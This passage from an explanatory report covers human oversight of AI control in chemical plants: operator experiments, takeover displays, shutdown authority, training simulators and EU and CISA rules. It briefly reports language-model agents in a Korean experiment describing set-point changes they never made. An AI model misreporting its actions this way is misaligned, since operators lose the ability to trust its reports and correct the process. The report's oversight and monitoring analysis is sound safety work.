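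Reaction time did not help predict who would fail. The number of alarms and the type of fault predicted failure best. The AI's clearest benefit, faster reactions, therefore had little to do with the outcome on this plant. Speed could matter more on the example reactor, where the operator has five minutes between the alarm and the trip. Saving three minutes there would leave time to try a second remedy.

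### Workload and situation awareness

Volunteers with and without AI advice scored about the same on the workload questionnaire overall, and on mental demand, time pressure and effort. Only frustration was significantly lower with the AI (p = 0.02 or 0.04, depending on the test). In a subset of 31 people, heart rate was also slightly lower with the AI, but the difference was of borderline significance.

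These results suggest that the advice made the task somewhat less frustrating and did not add to the overall workload. Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the AI noticeably reduces workload, which is a stronger claim than their data allow. They tested many measures, and some will differ by chance. Abbas and colleagues, in the journal version of their own paper, lower the threshold for significance to 0.0019 to allow for this, and neither the frustration result nor the heart rate result would meet it.

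The evidence on situation awareness is less favourable. The volunteers' ratings of their own awareness did not differ between the groups, but the AI group scored significantly lower overall when researchers questioned the volunteers during the faults. The abstract of the paper by Abbas and colleagues describes an increase in awareness, but its results section reports a decrease, which agrees with the other analyses.

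The groups answered somewhat different questions, however. When an alarm came up, researchers asked the volunteers without AI which alarm they should check first and why, but asked the AI group what the AI's advice was about, sometimes as early as the second minute instead of the sixth. This could explain some of the gap.

That explanation is probably incomplete. After acting, all the volunteers answered the same final question: what would now change in the system, and why? The AI group scored significantly lower here as well. They had often made the right correction sooner but were less able to predict its effect. An operator who overrides an AI needs that ability, because choosing a better set point requires predicting what the process will do.

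Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) note the same trade-off in their work on computer-based procedures in the nuclear industry, where automation may reduce workload but also weaken situation awareness and lead people to trust it too much or too little. The formaldehyde volunteers used the AI for less than an hour, so the experiment could not measure over-reliance or loss of manual skill over months of use.

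### Volunteers who used procedures, the AI or both

The volunteers with AI advice could still use the on-screen procedures, and many preferred them. Eye tracking shows that the group as a whole looked more at the AI's advice than at the procedures, but individuals differed. Abbas and colleagues selected six of them for comparison in pairs:

| Pair | Quicker recovery | Better situation awareness |
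|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's steps; followed its steps and exact values | AI's steps | AI's steps and values |
| Followed written procedures; followed the AI's steps and values | AI's steps and values | AI's steps and values |
| Checked the AI against procedures; followed the AI's steps and values | AI's steps and values | AI's steps and values |

The person who relied on procedures also had more alarms and worse consequences than the one who relied on the AI, which fits the group averages for the simple faults. In the last row, the volunteer who checked the AI's advice against a written procedure recovered more slowly and ended with worse consequences. This is more worrying, because a careful operator should check advice that way. The researchers chose these six people for their habits, so the two people in any pair may differ mainly in ability. The pairs can suggest what to test in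 a larger experiment, but a plant should not base a rule on them.

Although the AI group as a whole scored lower on situation awareness, volunteers in that group who accepted more of the AI's advice tended to score higher. This is probably because two of the group's three awareness questions were about the advice, so people who had read it carefully could answer them better. The correlation does not show that following an AI's advice improves an operator's understanding of the process.

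According to observers' notes in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), the AI's advice repeated much of the written procedure in a shorter form. Volunteers who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two conflicted. They became confused, lost trust in the AI and stopped using it. Others turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time for the full procedure.

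One remedy would be to show the advice inside the procedure. The screen could mark the step the AI recommends and grey out the steps classed as unnecessary, giving the reason. The operator would then read one text and could see what the AI had left out.

Amazu and colleagues suggest hiding the AI's advice at first, so that operators rely on their own judgement and ask for help if they need it. This might protect situation awareness, but they did not test it, and operators would lose the early warning that probably accounted for much of the time saved. A plant could instead display the suspected fault immediately and keep the recommended action one click away, though this works only if the AI is advisory.

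### Telling a process disturbance from the AI's own action

Wheatley (2025) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Abnormal Situation Management*, presented at a chemical engineering conference in Adelaide, that AI will make abnormal situations harder to recognise. Once AI acts in several parts of a plant, operators will find it harder to tell which changes come from the process and which from the AI's attempts to correct it. Wheatley, an electrical engineer who specialises in safety-related control systems, expects regulators to keep people as a layer of protection, so people would still have to make the final decision, but with a less clear view of the process.

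Suppose an operator returns to the example reactor's screen and finds the temperature steady at 255 °C, but the coolant valve has moved from 40% to 55% open. Deposits may be building up in the cooling jacket, so the PID controller needs more coolant to hold the same temperature. Or the AI may have raised the feed rate, and the controller is removing the extra heat. The temperature, its set point and the valve position look the same in both cases, but deposits mean the jacket will need cleaning, whereas the higher feed rate may need no response.

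The AI could also hide the problem by cutting the feed as the jacket fouls. The valve position and the temperature would stay the same, and only production would fall. The operator might not learn about the fouling until weeks later, when the AI can't cut the feed any further.

Ordinary controllers also hide disturbances. A PID controller holds the temperature at 255 °C until its valve is fully open, so operators learn to watch the valve. Wheatley's argument is therefore stronger for an AI that moves several set points at once, leaving no single reading to watch, than for one that changes a single set point the operator can see.

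Wheatley offers no data, and the formaldehyde experiments cannot settle the question because their AI never adjusted the process. The closest supporting evidence is the phone calls from operators at Yokkaichi, who were nervous about the AI's unfamiliar valve movements. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could let the AI write set points on the formaldehyde simulator, introduce fouling in half the runs, and ask volunteers whether the process or the AI had caused each change. Half the volunteers would see a label on every value the AI had written.

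### What the screen has to show

An operator who may override an AI has to know whether the AI caused the current value, whether its next action will make things worse, how much time is left, and how to take control. The screen needs to show information for each of these. The middle column gives an example for a reactor that has settled at 258 °C.

| What to show | On the example reactor | Experimental support |
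|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the current value | 258 °C, AI, 14:02; previously 255 °C, operator, 13:10 | None |
| What the AI will do next | 259 °C at 14:12, to raise output | Indirect: early advice sped up simple corrections |
| Distance to the permitted range and the trip | 2 °C below the highest permitted set point; 17 °C below the trip, or 8.5 minutes if the coolant pump fails | None for this display |
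| How to take over | One button that disconnects the AI and holds the present set point | Observed mistakes, but no controlled comparison |

The label showing who wrote a value should come from the controller's actual mode and the log of accepted commands, not from the target mode or the AI's report of what it did. Marking each AI command on the trend graph would also help operators diagnose the fouled jacket. If the valve moved from 40% to 55% with no AI command marked before the move, the cause is probably in the process. Operators could check further with a button that pauses the AI for a few minutes, since any change that continues during the pause comes from the process, the remaining controllers or the delayed effect of an earlier command.

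The display should show the expected result of following the AI's advice and when to look for it. Volunteers who could not tell whether a correction was working often abandoned it and tried something else, which was sometimes wrong. Some of the written procedures made this worse by leaving out how long to wait. Mietkiewicz and colleagues propose a "What If" display that would show the consequences of following the advice. Their diagram already predicts ten minutes ahead, so the display could put the AI's 259 °C beside the operator's 252 °C and plot the expected temperature for each. They have not tested this display, and an operator might trust the plotted curve too much when the model behind it does not fit the fault.

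The screen needs to show the distance to each limit in both degrees and minutes, because a 17 °C margin is comfortable on a slow process but small on a fast one. It should also show the two limits separately, since one applies to the set point and the other to the measured temperature. Both distances should be on the same screen as the AI's value, unlike the flows in and out of the Texas City tower, which were on separate screens.

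During the formaldehyde experiments, a participant who meant to close the view of the methanol tank pressed the emergency shutdown button instead. Both buttons were blue. The researchers had already changed the shutdown button's colour once, after a similar mistake. Amazu and colleagues recommend keeping navigation buttons away from the emergency shutdown button.

The takeover button needs the same separation from the shutdown button. An operator who presses shutdown to override the AI stops the plant unnecessarily, and one who presses takeover in a real emergency leaves it running. Several volunteers also failed to notice new AI advice at first, so the screen should draw attention to any change in who controls the loop. After a takeover, it should show clearly that the AI is disconnected and that the emergency shutdown system is still active.

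## Simulator studies: who should order a shutdown, and how operators train to take over

A takeover button helps only if somebody presses it in time. Some faults can develop faster than an operator can diagnose them, so the plant needs a rule on whether a program may order a shutdown before the operator does. Research on such rules began in aviation and later spread to cars and simulated plants.

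### The dispute over final authority

Supporters of *human-centred automation* hold that a person must keep final authority over automation at all times, because people answer for the system's safety and computers can fail through faulty hardware, software errors or bad data. Critics reply that the person may have no time to use this authority. The engineer William Rouse argued in 1988 that people need an aid most when they have the least attention to spare for instructing it. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, quotes Rouse and argues that authority should pass between people and automation as the situation changes.

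Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, devised a ten-level scale of automation that helps to locate the disagreement. Three of its levels matter most for a shutdown:

| Level | What the program does | On the example reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Acts only if a person approves | Asks whether to cut the feed, and waits |
| 6 | Acts unless a person vetoes it within a set time | Cuts the feed after 60 seconds if nobody objects |
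| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Cuts the feed and displays a message |

A person has final authority only up to level 5. The reactor's trip at 275 °C works at level 7, so process plants settled part of this dispute long ago by giving automation final authority. The open question is whether a program, perhaps an AI, should also be able to stop the reactor earlier, for example at 266 °C because the coolant pump seems to have failed.

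Vetoing that earlier shutdown is an ordinary override as long as the plant does not count the program as a protection layer, but vetoing the trip would be a bypass.

### Inagaki's argument and the simulated plants

Inagaki's main example is an engine failure during take-off. Below a certain speed the pilot should brake, and above it the aircraft should take off and then make an emergency landing. Near that speed the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, judge it, decide and start braking. The alert may be false, and the pilot may be unsure whether to believe it.

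Inagaki assigned a loss to each mistake and calculated the expected loss after an alert. The pilot should make the decision if the aircraft is well below the critical speed, and the computer should make it if the aircraft has almost reached that speed and the pilot might hesitate. Between those cases, the answer depends on the circumstances. The proof depends on its assumed losses and probabilities, but it shows that a fixed rule can be worse than one that changes with the time left.

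A clearer display could let the pilot keep the decision for longer. Pilots must work out whether "engine failure" means stop or go, so Inagaki proposed displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead. In his later experiments with Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with the better display alone than when authority could pass to the computer.

Inagaki and two colleagues simulated an emergency procedure for a ruptured steam-generator tube in a nuclear plant. They used simulated operators, not real ones, and varied the reliability of both the operators and the equipment. The task was finished soonest, on average, at level 6, while the simulated operator's mental load was lowest at level 7. The best level therefore depended on whether the designers wanted to shorten the task or reduce the operator's mental load.

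In a study published in 2000, Moray, Inagaki and Itoh tested people in a simulated plant. They varied how reliably the automation diagnosed faults, how quickly the faults developed, and whether people managed the faults alone or with automation. They counted accidents, false shutdowns and control errors. People found it hard to control the process while also managing a fault, and the experimenters concluded that automation must have final authority when time is critical. But people could prevent unnecessary shutdowns, which is a reason to leave slower faults to them.

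Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, analysed people's trust in automation that took safety actions they could not stop. People kept trusting automation that was never wrong, but their trust tended to fall if it was highly reliable and still made occasional mistakes. Trust also fell when people disagreed with automation that was right. Plants with automatic shutdown should therefore show operators the readings that triggered each shutdown, or operators may lose confidence in the system even when it works.

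### Comparing a late operator with a needless shutdown

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compare a computer that warns a driver with one that brakes by itself. Their formulas also fit a plant operator:

P(warning prevents the accident) = P(detects danger) × P(detects that nobody has acted) × P(person responds)

P(automatic action prevents it) = P(detects danger) × P(detects that nobody has acted)

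Suppose the program detects 95% of pump failures and is 99% reliable at detecting that the operator has not acted. Automatic shutdown then works 94% of the time. If the operator responds to nine warnings in ten, a warning works 85% of the time. Automatic shutdown always does at least as well at preventing the accident, because it removes one step that can fail. But a false detection then stops the plant instead of only distracting the operator with a false warning.

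To compare the two losses, let p be the probability that a warning is real, q the probability that the operator fails to act in time, L the expected loss if nobody acts, and C the cost of a needless shutdown. A real fault needs a shutdown whoever orders it, so that cost cancels out. Assume too that the operator recognises every false warning. The remaining expected losses per warning are:

Waiting for the operator = p × q × L

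Automatic shutdown = (1 − p) × C

Suppose that on the example reactor nine warnings in ten are real, a needless shutdown costs $300,000 and a vessel explosion costs $100 million. The trip and the relief valve each fail 1 time in 100, as before. L is then $100 million × 0.01 × 0.01 = $10,000 with both in service, and $1 million with the trip in bypass.

| Situation | Operator fails | Loss from waiting | Loss from automatic shutdown |
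|---|---|---|---|
| Trip working, five minutes left | 1 time in 10 | $900 | $30,000 |
| Trip working, one minute left | 1 time in 2 | $4,500 | $30,000 |
| Trip in bypass, five minutes left | 1 time in 10 | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| Trip in bypass, one minute left | 1 time in 2 | $450,000 | $30,000 |

The state of the trip matters more here than the operator's speed. If the trip is working, waiting is better even when the operator has only a minute, because the trip will probably act if the operator doesn't. The early automatic shutdown is better in both cases when the trip is in bypass.

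The least certain number is p, the share of warnings that are real. If the program checks the pump every minute and wrongly reports a failure once in 100,000 checks, it will order about five needless shutdowns a year. If the pump really fails once every ten years, only about 2% of the warnings will be real. The loss from an automatic shutdown then rises to about $294,000 per warning, while waiting costs about $10,000 even in the last row. A program with such a low error rate can still be too unreliable to stop a plant, so it would be better to require two independent signs of failure, such as low coolant flow and no current in the pump motor.

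The plant also cannot settle a question about people's lives by comparing costs, so it should first reject any design that misses its accident target and use this comparison only to choose among the rest.

For the example reactor, the sensible rule is to warn the operator while the trip is working and to allow an automatic shutdown while the trip is bypassed. With five minutes left, level 6 would let the operator stop a mistaken shutdown. A process as fast as Rathwell's polyethylene reactor needs an automatic sequence at all times.

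The operator should be able to order a shutdown under any of these rules. In driving-simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan review, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but were less willing to accept a system that blocked a lane change they wanted to make. A plant operator might likewise accept a program that orders a forgotten shutdown but resent one that blocks an order to shut down, and blocking that order would also be dangerous.

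### What happens when an automated aid fails

People who use a reliable aid often stop checking what it does. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, describes an experiment in which 20 students used a cruise control that could brake only gently. In the first three trials, they had to judge when to brake harder themselves. In the next seven, they received an alert whenever the car ahead braked too sharply for the system to handle. In the 11th trial, the car ahead braked sharply but no alert came. The students responded significantly late, although they had managed without the alert in the first three trials.

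In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found similar behaviour in a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which is closer to a process plant. They gave 24 people an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The participants checked too few readings before accepting its advice, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least. Participants who had experienced the aid failing during training checked more, but this did not reliably stop them from following wrong advice. Failure drills therefore help but are not enough on their own.

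In 2012 Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch compared three aids with different amounts of automation on the same kind of simulator. All three helped while they were available, but people who had used the most automated one had trouble returning to manual control after it was gone. Too little checking was a problem with all three.

Onnasch and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments found the same trade-off more generally. More automation improved routine performance but reduced people's situation awareness and made them perform worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. This supports showing operators a suspected fault before a recommended action. The analysis counted statistically significant results instead of averaging effect sizes, so it can't be used to estimate how much slower a plant's operators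 would become.

The formaldehyde experiments used newer AI advice but cannot settle whether operators would reject a lasting error, because they never included one.

Operators can also trust automation too little. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes misuse (relying on automation inappropriately) from disuse (rejecting automation that would help). Abe, Itoh and Tanaka, in *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems*, found that false alarms reduced drivers' trust and made them slower to brake. Operators who experience several needless shutdowns may likewise respond late to a necessary one. Training therefore has to teach operators when to leave the AI running as well as when to stop it.

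### Six hours of trouble at an air separation plant

An accident at a steelworks in Nanjing, China, shows the same problems on a working plant. *Shadow operator* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes an air separation unit that supplies the works with oxygen. When the steelworks needs 5% more oxygen, the unit has 20 minutes to deliver it, and an operator makes 80 to 100 adjustments in that time. The plant gave this job to a model predictive controller, which uses a model of the process to calculate the adjustments. The controller is conventional software, but it puts operators in the same position as a closed-loop AI does.

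During an automatic change of output, an engineer recalibrated an instrument that measured argon and left it reading about 2.6% too low. The controller acted on the false reading, and the operators did not understand its unusual moves. They switched it off only when an alarm sounded because a purity reading had reached 97%. By then nitrogen was disrupting the argon column. Their manual corrections were slow and ineffective, and the purity reading fell below 92%, the point at which production must stop. The accident lasted six hours, wasted a large amount of argon and seriously affected steel production.

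Disconnecting the controller before the calibration might have prevented this, if someone had also checked the new reading before reconnecting the controller. The later part of the accident needed a different remedy, because the operators had full authority to take over and did so, but lacked the skill to recover.

### Bainbridge's argument and the replies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described this difficulty forty years earlier. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, who get the hardest tasks and little practice at them. Bainbridge (1983) points out that when an operator has to take over, something is probably already wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. An unpractised operator may also overcorrect and make the process swing, and then be unable to tell whether the original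 fault or the corrections caused the swings.

Automation could make a system safer even if each takeover becomes riskier. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) lists typical failure probabilities of 0.01 for a trained person who is not under stress and 0.1 for an operator responding to an alarm. At those rates, an operator who makes 100 routine interventions a year would fail about once a year. If an AI handled 95 of them and the other five came as alarms, the operator would fail about once every two years. The AI would have to handle at least 90 of the 100 to avoid increasing the number of failures. But the remaining failures could be worse, because the AI would already have dealt with the easy cases.

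Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, in *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, discuss Strauch's finding that Bainbridge's ironies still hold, although aviation has become safer, and Endsley's argument that the more reliable automation becomes, the less ready people are to take over from it. Nylin and colleagues propose changing the takeover itself. Their automation would consult the operator when it could no longer do the whole job, and the two would keep working in parallel, for example with the person setting goals while the automation makes plans.

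On the example reactor, an AI that lost its feed-composition reading could prompt the operator for a safe temperature and continue to hold the reactor there, which would be easier than handing back every loop at once. But this works only if the AI detects that it has a problem, and the Nanjing controller did not.

The strongest answer to Bainbridge is to give operators back the practice they are missing. That practice has to include the ESD system, which acts so rarely that operators get few chances to learn how it behaves. *Integrated Simulation Environment For ProSafe-RS Safety System* (Murakami, Matsuda and colleagues) describes a Yokogawa simulator that trains people on the DCS and the ESD system together. Operators could use such a simulator to practise overriding the AI and then see that the trip still works.

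### The air separation training simulator

After the Nanjing accident, Yang and colleagues built a simulator in which the controller trains the operator. It works on ten variables, mostly valve positions, and takes five roles:

- *Demonstrator.* It changes the plant's output while the trainee watches. The trainee can rewind and watch again.
- *Partner.* It starts with all ten variables and passes them to the trainee one after another.
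- *Operation advisor.* The trainee runs everything and can ask for help. The simulator then stops the trainee's clock, calculates the next few moves, displays them and returns the process to its state before the request.
- *Safety supervisor.* A trainee who cannot cope hands over control. The supervisor steadies the process and keeps control until the trainee orders a return to manual.
- *Troublemaker.* It runs the process automatically and may make deliberate mistakes. The trainee has to decide whether to leave it in charge.

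The safety supervisor takes control and gives it back only on request. This avoids surprising the trainee, but an overwhelmed trainee may not think to ask, as Rouse's argument implies. The published procedure also doesn't check that the process is steady before control returns, though in the demonstration the process had settled first. In a real plant, the screen should show the current valve positions and which way the process is moving before the operator accepts control.

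The supervisor could also teach a bad habit, because trainees in the simulator get out of trouble by handing the process to the controller. In the Nanjing accident, the controller was causing the trouble. Later lessons should not let trainees hand over the process, and should not pause the clock for advice.

The troublemaker has nine faulty modes and one correct one, chosen at random. It makes three types of mistakes, which the designers can combine. It may aim for the wrong targets because its model no longer matches the plant, move the valves at uncoordinated speeds, or act on a false measurement, as happened in the accident.

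### What the trainees learned

Yang and colleagues tested the method on two novices with similar starting skills. One trained with the simulator's first four roles, and the other with the plant's chief operator, who had averaged 97.6 out of 100 in a skills competition. Both took 27 examinations in which they changed the plant's output by hand, without help. The scores combined safety, product purity, speed and energy use.

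The simulator's trainee did worse in the first eight examinations but better from the ninth on, averaging 91.7 against 85.3 over the last six.

Both trainees then supervised the troublemaker through three tasks, each with a mistake at a set time. The simulator's trainee took over sooner and scored higher in all three. Even the fastest takeover came 114 seconds after the mistake. Yang and colleagues attribute the delay to the slow process, in which a wrong move takes time to show. Mistakes might show sooner on a faster process, but the operator would also have less time to correct them.

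With one person per method, the difference could easily come from the people. The experiment also leaves three gaps that matter for training:

- The simulator's trainee had not practised with the troublemaker before the test. The result suggests that watching a controller work correctly helps people recognise its mistakes, but it is no evidence that failure drills help.
- All three tasks contained a mistake. A trainee who always took over early would have scored well, so the test did not measure needless takeovers.
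- Nobody tested the trainees again months later, so the results do not show how long the skill lasts.

### A training programme for operators who supervise AI

The evidence supports a programme with five parts. On the example reactor it could look like this:

| Part | What operators practise | Evidence | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual running | Holding 250 °C and changing the feed rate with the AI off | Nanjing trainees improved with repeated manual tests | How many hours keep the skill |
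| AI-failure drills | Finding wrong targets, badly timed moves and false readings | The 24-person life-support experiment | Whether the benefit lasts, or carries over to working plants |
| Stopping the AI | Disconnecting it, checking the control mode and holding a safe temperature | Slow recovery in the Nanjing accident | Whether drills make operators stop a real AI sooner |
| Shutdown drills | Deciding between an override and a shutdown, with the ESD system simulated too | The lack of practice with real trips | The effect on decisions in an emergency |
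| Refreshers | Repeating all of these without warning | Loss of manual performance in laboratory studies | The right interval |

Operators should learn manual running first, because recognising a bad AI is of little use to an operator who cannot hold the reactor at 250 °C by hand. The simulator can pass control over one variable at a time, as the partner in Nanjing does. Operators can then run the real reactor by hand in steady conditions, perhaps for one shift a month, but should practise start-ups and pump failures on the simulator. A plant should set a pass mark and let nobody supervise the AI before reaching it. Bayer instead let operators at Institute decide how much to practise.

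Before the failure drills, operators should watch the AI handle disturbances correctly and predict its next action. Operators could similarly learn how the AI behaved during the six-month review at Yokkaichi, but they did not practice taking over from it.

The drills should then mix faulty and correct runs. In one, the temperature sensor might read 5 °C low, so the AI lets the reactor get too hot. In another, the AI might make an unusual but correct move. Instructors should record how long each operator takes to notice a fault, how long the reactor takes to settle afterwards, and how often the operator stops an AI that was right. Without the last measure, the drills would reward operators for always distrusting the AI. About half the runs could be correct at first. Later sessions need long correct stretches, because the cruise-control students became slow only after a series of reliable alerts.

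Operators should also practice stopping the AI on the real plant, in calm conditions and with the trip in service. Once a month, without notice, a supervisor could ask an operator to do this. The operator would disconnect the AI without phoning anyone, confirm on the screen that it can no longer write values, and run the reactor for half an hour before deciding whether to reconnect the AI. Thanking operators for a stop that proves unnecessary will probably do more to encourage them to stop the AI when they need to than adding another page to the procedure.

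In shutdown drills, operators should sometimes face a fault that no override can fix. For example, the coolant pump fails, the spare doesn't start and the AI still recommends 255 °C. The operator should press the shutdown button before the trip acts. In another run, the trip itself fails, so the operator has to use the manual shutdown. The instructor should also include a false warning, since people were good at preventing needless shutdowns in the experiment by Moray, Inagaki and Itoh.

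The refresher interval is the least certain part of the training. Federal rules require refresher training on procedures at least every three years, which is probably too infrequent for a manual skill that operators rarely use. A plant could start with a session every three months and score each operator's first attempt, without a warm-up, because operators won't get one before a real failure. If those scores stay level for a year, the plant could try six months. If they fall, it should shorten the interval or add more manual running. The plant should also repeat the failure drills whenever a retrained AI behaves differently, because operators will be used to how the old version behaved.

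## Official rules for AI in plants: the 2025 joint guidance, the EU AI Act and safety standards

Plants that train operators this way do so mostly by choice. IEC 61511 and the American process safety rules mention AI rarely or not at all, so they apply to it only indirectly. Newer texts address AI directly: guidance from nine security agencies, the European Union's AI Act, ISO and IEC documents on functional safety, and Japanese guidelines for plants. Of these, only the AI Act is law, and its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

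### The joint guidance of December 2025

The nine agencies come from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Their voluntary guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), is published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, including a plant's DCS.

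The agencies recommend that plants limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays in the AI's response. They warn that when AI influences control directly, "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". Several of their recommendations address this situation, and the right-hand column applies them to the example reactor, with invented numbers.

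| Recommendation | On the example reactor |
|---|---|
| Revert to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails | The PID controller drops to automatic and holds 250 °C |
| Set thresholds for leaving AI control | The DCS disconnects the AI above 262 °C, or when its forecast is 3 °C wrong for ten minutes |
| Plan how to bypass or replace the AI | The procedure names the control mode to select and the person to inform afterwards |
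| Log the AI under an identity of its own | The log reads "258 °C, AI", never "258 °C, operator 3" |
| Train staff to check the AI against other sensors | The operator compares the reading with a second thermometer at the outlet |

Bypassing an AI in this sense is an override, because the protective functions stay active.

Besides helping accident investigations, a separate identity for the AI lets a command check distinguish its commands from a person's. The check at the Korean air-handling plant refuses an AI's value if a person has recently written one. If the AI logged in with an operator's account, the check could mistake the AI's commands for a person's, or an operator's correction for another command from the AI.

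CISA and its partners are firmer about language models. They write that such AI "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because it may generate plausible but false information. The Korean agents' descriptions of set-point changes they had never made are an example. That experiment arguably still followed the recommendation, since fixed code decided which commands to accept. But on a hazardous process, choosing set points is hard to separate from making safety decisions. When the coolant pump is running abnormally, choosing between 252 and 258 °C is a safety decision, even though both values are inside the permitted range. A plant that lets a language model write set points should therefore disconnect it whenever a safety-related reading becomes doubtful.

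The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI permanent access to it. Advisory AI fits this easily because a person enters the recommended value. Closed-loop AI needs a connection to the controllers, so it should run on a computer inside the control network rather than on a vendor's remote server.

The agencies expect that, as a plant gains experience, its software safety thresholds can shift from fixed values to anomaly detection. This is a poor fit for a hazardous plant, where anomaly detection should supplement the fixed limits, not replace them. Engineers can test a fixed limit of 262 °C thoroughly, but a program trained on the Texas City start-ups might have classified overfilling as normal.

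### Whether a stop control puts a person in the loop

Most closed-loop AI falls short of the guidance if "in the loop" means that a person approves every value. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish three roles that people often confuse. A human *in the loop* must approve an action before it happens. A human *on the loop* supervises a system that acts by itself and can interrupt it or take control. A human *in command* sets the goals and safety limits in advance.

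By these definitions, approving the permitted range is command, and keeping a stop button is supervision. Neither puts a person in the loop:

| AI | Who approves each value | The person's role |
|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi column, first six months | The operator, who types it in | In the loop |
| Yokkaichi column since 2022 | Nobody | On the loop |
| Cooling trial with Trane | Nobody | On the loop |
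| Korean language-model agents | Fixed code | On the loop |

The guidance can also be read more loosely, because the agencies recommend that plants "limit" unattended AI control rather than ban it. Where AI is actively updating control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, other sensors or changes of state to determine when a person has to intervene. On the reactor, the AI might move the set point freely between 248 and 255 °C but need an operator's approval to go higher, to act during a start-up or to continue when two sensors give conflicting readings.

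The looser reading is better for fast control, because approval becomes less meaningful as the number of requests grows. The Yokkaichi operators judged one decision every 15 minutes, or 32 in an eight-hour shift, and managed this for six months. The cooling AI chose 12 values every five minutes, or 1,152 values in 96 sets per shift. An AI that wrote one reactor set point a minute would need 480 approvals per shift, too many for an operator's approval to be a real check.

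Sharma and Pursiainen similarly recommend supervision for steady operation and prior approval for decisions with serious consequences, and they expect one system to switch between the two. They argue from earlier literature, largely about robots in infrastructure, so they have no measurements from a control room. Still, this division suits process plants, because the accidents at Texas City and Institute both happened during start-ups. A plant with closed-loop AI should describe its operators as supervisors, then decide which few moves still need their approval.

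### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act legally requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, the company that supplies the AI, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the AI or specify them for the deployer, the company that uses it, to carry out.

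The people who oversee the system must be able to do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| Power | On the example reactor |
|---|---|
| Disregard the output | The AI recommends 258 °C and the operator leaves the set point at 250 °C |
| Override it | The AI writes 258 °C and the operator enters 252 °C |
| Reverse it | The operator restores the 250 °C that the AI replaced |
| Stop the system | The operator disconnects the AI and the PID controller takes over |

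Reversing an output does not always reverse its effect. An operator can restore a set point in seconds, but the reactor takes minutes to cool.

The stop control has to let the system halt "in a safe state". This duty applies to the AI system, so a button that disconnects the AI can satisfy it without shutting down the plant, provided that the remaining control is safe. A controller that holds the last set point may not be safe. If the AI had raised the set point to 260 °C before the operator stopped it, the reactor would stay at the top of its range. Engineers therefore need to choose the fallback set point beforehand.

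Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware that people tend to trust an AI's output automatically, particularly when it makes recommendations. Awareness may not be enough to prevent over-reliance, since in the life-support experiment even people who had experienced the aid's failure in training sometimes followed its wrong advice.

An inspector would also find it hard to judge whether the oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. A checklist might cover whether a stop button exists and whether the overseer is trained. An empirical test would have people supervise the AI for a set time and measure whether they notice and correct bad outputs. The checklist is cheap, but ineffective oversight can pass it. The test gives real evidence, but it takes expertise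 and money, and nobody has settled how often to repeat it after the software or staff changes.

The Yokkaichi column would pass the first item on such a checklist because its operators could stop the AI, but the checklist would not show that they phoned to ask whether they were allowed to. Process plants can test human oversight more easily than most users of AI can. Langer and colleagues point out that a requirement such as fairness may have no agreed right answer to test against. On a reactor simulator, however, the instructor knows the true temperature and which sensor is wrong, so drills with hidden AI failures could also serve as evidence of compliance.

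### When a set-point optimiser is high-risk

An AI system can be classed as high-risk under the Act by two main routes. The first is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses. According to Sharma and Pursiainen's summary, the infrastructure uses on that list are safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and utilities such as water, gas, heating and electricity. The second route covers AI that is a safety component of a product under the European product safety laws listed in Annex I.

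Both routes depend on the term "safety component", which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed. Under its seventh recital, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems intended solely for purposes such as "performance optimisation" or "automation" do not have one. Building an AI system into a regulated product does not by itself give it a safety function.

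This gives the following results for four hypothetical systems:

| AI system | Listed sector | Safety purpose | High-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises output on the example reactor | No | No | No |
| Saves energy at a waterworks | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Stops a waterworks pump to prevent an accident | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cuts the reactor's feed to prevent overheating | No | Yes | Only through product safety law |

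An ordinary chemical plant or refinery is therefore not covered because of its sector alone, however dangerous its process. A gas-treatment plant that feeds a public network is more likely to be covered, because "gas" is on the list. Of the product laws, the one on pressure equipment is the most likely to cover the reactor's protective AI, if a supplier sells the AI as part of the vessel's safety equipment and the law requires an outside assessment.

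The waterworks optimiser is only "probably" outside because a recital helps interpret a law's articles but does not replace them. Under the original Act, as Sharma and Pursiainen describe it, safety components also included those whose failure might endanger health, safety or property. A bad set point could do that, so a regulator could argue that the optimiser is a safety component, though the new recital makes that argument harder to win.

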